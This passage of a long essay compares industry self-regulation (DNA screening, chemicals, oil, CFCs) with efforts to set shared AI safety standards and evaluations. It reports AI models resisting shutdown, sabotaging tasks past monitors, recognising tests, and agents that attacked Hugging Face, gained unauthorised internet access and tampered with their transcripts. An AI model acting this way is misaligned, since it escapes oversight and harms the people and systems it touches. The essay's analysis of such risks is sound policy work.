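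The US government nearly lowered the screening standard. Its draft guidelines of November 2009 asked suppliers to flag an order only if the sequence was closer to something on an official list of dangerous agents than to anything off the list. This method would have missed the SARS virus, which officials had kept off the list to avoid slowing public health research. At a workshop on the draft, one participant warned that suppliers who wanted cheap screening would adopt the government's method and others would have to follow to stay competitive. An outside authority can therefore weaken a standard that firms already follow, which is a risk for AI developers whose filters go beyond what the law requires.

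### From a shared code to a binding rule

For years the main weakness of the DNA codes was enforcement. The IASB planned to award a seal of approval and considered testing companies' screening with fake orders. But in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes the IGSC's protocol in 2026 as "largely an honor system". Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

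Tucker expected market pressure to make suppliers screen orders. He thought screening was so cheap that a company couldn't undercut its rivals by skipping it, and that big customers would insist on it. Gammack says screening is costly, delays some orders and makes companies turn away business, so a supplier that skips it may win the order. Both might have been right when they wrote. If DNA gets cheaper but an expert's time doesn't, the same review takes up a larger share of the price. Gammack also has an interest in a law that would bind his less careful competitors, but he could still be right about them.

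On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a binding policy for people who receive federal money for life sciences research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these grantees may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The 2009 draft set the threshold at 200. A federal standards agency will test the screening, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

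Privately funded buyers can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, points out that a terrorist could also order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together. Congress is considering bills that would cover everyone, and large American suppliers support such a law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says the industry's support helped screening gain political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture.

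A rule with penalties came 17 years after the two codes, even though the leading companies had agreed on most of the substance in 2009. The codes were still useful, because by then the companies could show that screening was workable and legislators didn't have to invent it.

### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The chemical industry had a single code, Responsible Care, and after Bhopal its managers could hardly deny that their products were dangerous. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether American companies that joined the programme reduced their pollution faster than companies that didn't.

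They used a federal database in which manufacturers report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of those companies were in the programme, rising to 160 by 1996. Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted each release:

weighted emissions = Σ (pounds of a chemical released ÷ its reportable quantity)

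The reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency response, so a very toxic chemical has a small one. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, which means a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

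The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others of their size and type. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, but this difference disappeared in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect. The results suggest that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, and there is weaker evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

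The industry's weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at first. They measured routine pollution rather than accidents, which are too rare to compare easily, so the study can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely.

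Differing beliefs about the hazard don't explain the result well. King and Lenox didn't ask managers what they believed, but companies inside and outside the programme made similar chemicals and read the same research. Nash found that trade associations imposed such codes only in industries the public distrusted, so a company could join to improve its reputation whatever it thought about the hazard.

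The lack of sanctions is a better explanation. The code had no outside checks, and by the time of the study the association hadn't expelled anyone for breaking it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose, an obstacle AI companies would also face.

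Differences in belief can also do more harm when rules are weak. King and Lenox point out that because each company chose how to reduce waste, it could have complied by using less paper in its offices. A manager who thought his factory's emissions were harmless could do just that and report progress, while one who was worried rebuilt the production line. A fixed target and an inspector would have forced both to cut emissions.

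Responsible Care later added outside verification. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes usually have both impartial checks and a threat from government or campaigners.

### Oil companies and the climate

In the early 1990s, most of the large Western oil companies jointly opposed limits on greenhouse gases through a lobby called the Global Climate Coalition. This looked more like the tobacco companies' joint denial than a disagreement among firms. BP broke with the others in May 1997, when its chief executive, John Browne, argued at Stanford that companies should start acting on climate change before scientists had conclusively proved its cause. That October, Lee Raymond of Exxon told an audience in Beijing that the case for man-made warming was far from settled.

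BP left the coalition, and Shell followed in 1998. BP promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10 per cent below their 1990 level, and said it reached the target about eight years early. But after the split, each company made its own promises instead of adopting a common rule, and Exxon made few. The coalition, which had opposed the Kyoto treaty, closed in 2002 after the US government had rejected the treaty.

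The companies eventually agreed on narrower goals. ExxonMobil and Chevron joined BP and Shell in the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative in 2018, and its members set a joint target for reducing leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. In December 2023, about 50 oil companies promised to nearly eliminate methane emissions from their wells by 2030 and to reach net-zero emissions from their own operations by 2050. Stopping a leak also saves gas that a company can sell, so even a manager who doubts climate science may want to do it.

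They made no such promise about the emissions from burning the oil and gas they sell, which cause most of the warming. BP had gone further on its own in 2020, saying it would cut production by 40 per cent within a decade. It reduced that target in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. No other company could hold BP to the target, and investors had complained that BP was falling behind rivals that kept drilling.

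It's hard to know how much the companies' beliefs mattered, because BP and Shell were based in Europe, where governments and customers were more worried about the climate, while Exxon was based in Texas. By the 2010s Exxon's leaders also accepted publicly that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, but the company still had a commercial reason to sell oil and went on expanding its output.

### What carries over to AI

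The cases differ in what the rule cost, who could punish a company for breaking it, and whether it held:

| Case | Cost of keeping the rule | Who could punish | Did the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco's joint denial | Little, since an admission invited lawsuits | Courts, if a company admitted the danger | For over 40 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Delay and more expensive laboratories | NIH, by withdrawing grants | Yes, and NIH loosened it |
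| DNA screening | Expert time on a small share of orders | Nobody much until 2026 | Among the leading suppliers, as far as outsiders could tell |
| Responsible Care | Whatever each company chose to spend | A trade association that expelled nobody | On paper |
| Oil and climate | Small for methane, very large for production | Nobody among the companies | No common rule on production |

AI developers' filters on biology questions are most like DNA screening, because they affect few customers and don't threaten the main product. If the comparison is sound, developers that disagree about loss of control may well keep similar filters for years, but will want a law once careless competitors start to take their customers. Slowing the development of more capable models is more like cutting oil production, because better models are what the companies sell. BP's retreat suggests that a developer acting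 alone may find a promise to slow down hard to keep, even if its leaders believe in the danger.

The worst AI disaster people fear has no precedent, whereas chemical companies had seen Bhopal and oil companies had a century of temperature records. Recombinant DNA is a closer comparison. In 1975, scientists had never seen an engineered microbe cause an epidemic and couldn't rule it out, but they still agreed on precautions. AI developers may therefore not have to wait for a catastrophe before they agree on a shared standard.

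But biologists could find out fairly quickly whether they had been too cautious by giving altered bacteria to mice and seeing whether the mice became ill. Unlike a weakened bacterium, an AI model might behave differently if it knows it is being tested, and OpenAI's Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are. A good test result would therefore be a weaker reason to relax an AI safeguard, and the more worried developers might never agree to relax one.

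A long record without disasters doesn't settle a dispute about a hazard. Suppose DNA suppliers investigate 1,000 flagged orders and find no terrorist. If 3 in every 1,000 flagged orders came from terrorists, the suppliers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Even a tenth of that rate could be intolerable if a single order led to a pandemic. Two AI developers who disagree about the danger could therefore see a similar record and still disagree.

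These five histories are too few and too unusual to support a general law of self-regulation. People remember them because something striking happened, and forget the industries in which firms quietly agreed on a rule or never thought of one. The cases also differ in more ways than there are cases. Rules held better where they were cheap to follow, but also where customers or funders cared, and where the hazard turned out to be smaller than people feared. If an engineered microbe had caused an epidemic in 1980, historians might now use Asilomar as an example of scientists who should never have set their own rules. King and Lenox warned that they had studied "a single case", although their data covered many companies.

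DNA synthesis may soon allow a better test, one that changes a single factor within an industry. From October 2027, certified American suppliers will face government tests, while suppliers that sell only to private buyers won't. With permission, researchers could send both groups the same harmless imitations of dangerous orders. Both groups know the same facts about pathogens, so a large difference in how many orders they catch would suggest that enforcement matters even where the hazard is well known. But the difference could also arise because more careful suppliers seek certification.

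## Whether shared scientific assessments can bring beliefs together

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays for decades before anyone suspected them of harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Producers called the theory speculative. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, nine days after scientists published a joint assessment. AI developers might agree about the hazard without waiting for a disaster if assessments could influence them in the same way.

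### How far science moved the CFC producers

Early estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear if production continued rose and then fell. The US National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, soon after Ronald Reagan's election made new rules unlikely. The estimates had barely begun to fall by then, so the lower chance of regulation explains the decision better than the science does.

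In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, which no model had predicted. The following year DuPont and the American industry's lobby group endorsed an international limit on CFCs, although scientists hadn't yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. American producers also expected their own government to regulate them, and a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years, but they would cost more, so few customers would buy them unless a rule restricted CFCs.

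The events of March 1988 are better evidence that science mattered. Six months earlier, in the Montreal Protocol, governments had agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-organised panel of more than 100 scientists, including one from DuPont, reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic loss. Although neither the treaty nor the substitutes for CFCs had changed much since 4 March, DuPont announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

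The panel seems to have changed DuPont's mind, but DuPont already faced a large compulsory cut in CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. AI developers have no substitute for more capable models, which are their main product. The ozone scientists could also measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas the companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it.

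### Two international assessments of AI

The closest equivalent to the ozone assessments began at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, where governments commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers, chairs the series. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Developers don't write the report. They take part mainly by commenting on drafts and publishing the test results and safety policies that the experts assess.

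The experts agreed more about what would make loss of control possible than about how likely it is. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, they thought it could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, but they cautioned that experts' views on its likelihood vary widely. In the report's previous edition, some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

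AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the experts found that current systems could not cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. That finding came five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Huang could cite the systems' current limits and Amodei their improvement, so the report gives them shared facts without requiring either to change his mind.

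The UN has since created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years and come from universities, companies, civil society and governments, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, though all members serve in a personal capacity. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour and the United States against.

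In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It saw no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. By the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it, a problem the panel called an "evidence dilemma".

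These statements are stronger than many executives would make, but the panel reached them by "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. Its summary also gave no probability of catastrophe. Zuckerberg could accept that methods of control are lacking today and still expect companies to find them in time, because customers won't use disobedient agents. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

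Experts have found it easier to agree on which questions need answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, another international document, lists ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI as a shared priority. People can support this research whether they expect the findings to be reassuring or frightening.

### What people from rival companies affirmed together

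In September 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with 20 others, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also agree that an explosion is possible, that people could lose control of the resulting systems, and that one company or state could gain so much power that nobody could check it, which is close to what Zuckerberg fears most.

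Most of their case depends on r, their term for the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software provides more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But good ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, the added research effort more than makes up for this and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the pace stays the same, and if r is below 1, it slows.

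Existing estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the figures behind those estimates and work out what would happen if nothing else got in the way:

1. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months.
2. After each doubling, the next would take about 76 per cent as long.
3. Nine doublings would therefore take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.
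4. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth would take about five weeks.

If r were exactly 1, the same nine doublings would take 40.5 months and progress would never speed up. The data can't rule that out, because in two of the three areas plausible values for r run from well below 1 to above 2. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was.

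Chan and colleagues leave several other obstacles unresolved. A shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion altogether if researchers need ever larger experiments as models grow, and the evidence on this is mixed. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

They are also cautious about remedies, so someone could agree with everything they say without agreeing to slow down. They ask governments to consider limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period, but also to weigh the harm of delaying benefits and the danger that a government might slow every company except its favourite.

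The paper shows that senior people at competing companies can describe a hazard in the same words, and it goes much further than the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction. Pachocki, Clark, Bengio and Hinton were already worried, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. No author listed Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI as an employer. A similar paper by Pachocki and Huang, setting out exactly where they disagreed, would better test whether joint work brings beliefs together.

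### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Each company turned off some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. In about 1,250 long conversations, a version of Claude posed as users and invented situations that might lead a model to misbehave. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, usually without information identifying the model being tested.

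Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned" but saw worrying behaviour in all of them. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own. OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was prone to flattering users. In tests, Anthropic's models sabotaged tasks without a monitor noticing much more often than OpenAI's did, though this was mostly because Anthropic's software suited them better.

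OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting other attempts to bypass their training. They made fewer false claims on difficult factual questions, partly because they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. In tests for scheming, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

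Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and two of OpenAI's models made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Neither company tested unreleased models, the kind that most alarmed staff at both companies in 2026.

Even so, each company published results that made its competitor look better in some respects. OpenAI wrote that developers should "hold each other accountable", which is close to what the nuclear utilities did through INPO. But Anthropic and OpenAI already agreed that misalignment was worth testing for. The exercise shows that such companies can agree on what a model did, but it gives little evidence about whether the results would persuade a company that disputed the hazard. Anthropic also expected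 such exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising. It thought companies could share more by publishing their tests for anyone to use.

They nearly repeated the exercise in 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the companies discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models and keep none of the data. Rai described the talks as continuing in September, but the headline of the article that broke the story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggested that the companies had stopped short. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), written for an investment site, says the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage.

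### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute directly tested whether discussion can bring people's beliefs about AI risk closer together (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were AI experts, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. For eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

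| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI does very severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups' views barely converged, although they understood each other's arguments well by the end. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at a wide range of tasks by 2100. They disagreed more about how quickly the consequences would follow and whether people would have time to respond. The sceptics also wanted much stronger evidence before believing that something unprecedented would happen.

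The most useful question the researchers found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

This debate took place when GPT-4 was new, and the question is much less hypothetical now. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The question was partly about behaviour like this, though the agents did not establish themselves beyond OpenAI's reach.

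In 2025 the institute checked forecasts that a larger group had made in 2022. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, so the results do not show that the people who feared AI were right.

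### Why the same evidence can push people further apart

People who respond sensibly to the same finding can end up disagreeing more. Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Anyone who accepts that should multiply their odds of a catastrophe by ten:

| | Worried group | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 20% | 0.12% | About 20 points |
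| After an alarming finding | 71% | 1.2% | About 70 points |
| After an equally strong reassuring finding | 2.4% | 0.01% | About 2 points |

Reassuring evidence would quickly bring the groups' beliefs together, but alarming evidence would first drive them further apart. Before the sceptics thought a catastrophe more likely than not, they would have to see evidence that was more than 800 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

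But in the earlier example with invented costs, a joint delay in training was worthwhile for any company that put the risk above 0.4 per cent. The sceptics would have refused to join when they put the risk at 0.12 per cent, but would agree if they raised their estimate to 1.2 per cent. An assessment might therefore help produce a common standard even if it widened the disagreement about the odds.

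### What would move each camp

Some of the disputes are about facts that researchers could establish within a few years:

| Dispute | What should reassure the more worried side | What should worry the less worried side |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI greatly speed up its own development? | Automation keeps growing but progress doesn't get faster | Progress keeps accelerating without much more computing power |
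| Can developers control more capable models? | Evaluators correctly predict how each new model will misbehave, several times in a row | Models deceive monitors in contained tests that sceptics helped to design |
| Do open weights help attackers more than defenders? | Attacks don't increase after a very capable model becomes public | Novices with an open model do much better at laboratory work on harmless substitutes for pathogens |

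Both sides should agree in advance on what would count as evidence. Otherwise, a sceptic can dismiss an alarming result because the test was artificial, and a worried researcher can dismiss a reassuring one because the model may have detected that it was being tested. The second objection will get harder to answer as models get better at detecting tests, even if researchers run them honestly.

People sometimes change their minds about the risk. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But he had worked on AI safety for years, and that summer's incidents didn't persuade Huang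 or Zuckerberg.

No safe experiment can settle the most important dispute, which is whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves. Developers would have to build such a system to find out, and if they couldn't control it, they might not be able to undo the consequences. Experiments on weaker models help only if those models fail in similar ways, which is also disputed.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose two executives both think that waiting a year would cut the risk of catastrophe from 3 to 2 per cent. One may refuse to wait because patients would die without medicines that AI could have discovered, while the other may agree to because a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from being born. Altman and Amodei's quarrel over how much authority to give AI, and LeCun's fear of centralised control,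 also depend partly on how much people value freedom and self-government. People could use an assessment to compare what would be lost under each choice, but they would still have to decide which losses matter more.

### Who controls the evidence

Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data on automated AI research exists only inside the companies doing it. A better estimate of r, for example, would require knowing how each company divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The companies publish some of these figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

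Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that until early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted strict control over evaluators' reports, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both had recently promised evaluators independence. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

They later agreed on better terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space and internal access at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly object. But SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological weapons, still needs approval to publish. That is unfortunate, because biological weapons are the hazard on which most companies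 would probably be willing to listen to a shared assessment.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

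The companies' control of the evidence undermines trust, especially in reassuring findings. When Anthropic reported that its own models were better at sabotage, readers had little reason to suspect it of hiding something worse about OpenAI's. If it reported that its next model was safe, they would want to know which tests it had left out. Yet reassuring findings could bring the two sides together fastest. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so a sceptic in Beijing or at Meta might doubt a favourable report even if the evaluators had seen everything they asked for.

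## Proposals for one standard of adequate safety, and what each asks companies to agree on

Companies can adopt a common rule before evidence resolves their disagreement about the risk, as the biologists at Asilomar did. By December 2026, AI developers had four main texts on which to base one. Two already had signatories, and the other two were proposals that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published on 30 November.

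| Text | What companies would do | Who accepts it | Who decides that safety is adequate | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Assess four serious risks and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others, but not Meta | The company, with an EU office reviewing its reasons | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act |
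| White House Accord (September 2026) | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | The company, its board and an auditor it hires | Nothing automatic |
| OpenAI's limits (November 2026) | Prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold | OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Obey a law on testing, evaluators and pace | Anthropic, in part | A government agency | The agency could block a model |

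### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to companies with the most capable general-purpose models. Each company must assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers and explains which tiers it would find unacceptable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it can't go on developing, selling or using the model as planned until it has reduced the risk.

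The chapter is precise about procedure. For example, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it. But the Code leaves each company to choose its own limits. One company might find a model unacceptable once it can disable the software that monitors it, and another only once it can copy itself to outside computers.

This freedom made it easier for companies with opposed views to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral accepted the whole Code. xAI signed the safety chapter but objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence and that talk of it was about creating God. The signatories had to accept a definition of loss of control, nearly the same as the one OpenAI's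 framework now uses, but they didn't have to agree on how likely it is.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. Signing would have required Meta to assess the risk of loss of control, for which its own framework had no threshold, but Kaplan didn't mention that risk. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

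A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it controls serious risks. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market. A signatory that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies.

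### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Brockman, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers, which are roughly as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
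2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Huang and Amodei could both sign the Accord because it avoids their dispute over how dangerous AI is. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus points out that it never mentions pacing, and the governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky points out that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

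The most specific promise is to stop models from hacking. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all attacked real systems by then, so the signatories could agree on this without agreeing about future AI.

The Accord says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should". The official found "will" only in a promise to meet regularly to establish standards. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the Accord also ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", but each company still decides what counts as doing it.

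Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Companies also appear free to choose which results to publish, according to 444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026). One company's auditor might try to get sabotage past its monitoring software, while another's might only confirm that the software was switched on, and both companies could then announce a clean audit. Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure argues in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need records of a model's training data, how the model changed and what it did in use.

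On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the company could meet both deadlines without changing how it trains a model.

*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the joint commitment. The Cato Institute, which likes the commitment's flexibility, suggests in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. Punishing a company that had never hired an auditor would be much easier than punishing one that had hired an undemanding auditor.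 Trump said the signatories would help police one another, but none of the four layers lets a company see a rival's audit.

Meta therefore refused to sign a text backed by fines and later signed one without them. The absence of fines could explain the change even if its leaders saw the hazard the same way both times, although its own model's attack on a real company may also have influenced them.

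### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It asks other frontier developers to join its promise never to give up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify how capable AI may become relative to people, who would check that limit, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in the post that NDTV Profit reproduces.

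OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Its published scores, such as 0.76, are log-perplexities (the average negative log probability per token). Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25. The natural logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.39, so the average negative log probability is about 1.39. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2.

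The way a company cuts text into tokens can greatly change a model's perplexity. Suppose two companies' models each give a whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one company cuts the sentence into 6 tokens, the typical probability per token is 1 in 4 and the perplexity is 4. If the other cuts it into 12, the typical probability is 1 in 2 and the perplexity is 2.

Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to test on the same text, which none of them could have trained on. Some outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run it through each company's unreleased models.

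Even a perfectly comparable score wouldn't measure danger. Suppose writing about viruses makes up a thousandth of the test text. If a model's log-perplexity on that part fell from 1.5 to 0.5, the model would be far better at predicting such text, but its overall score would fall by only 0.001, say from 0.760 to 0.759. The score is also the same whether or not the model can use the internet. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

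Perplexity might still be useful as a signal that more testing is due. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability. But companies would have to agree on the further tests and on which results should stop a model.

### Whether people can still monitor the model

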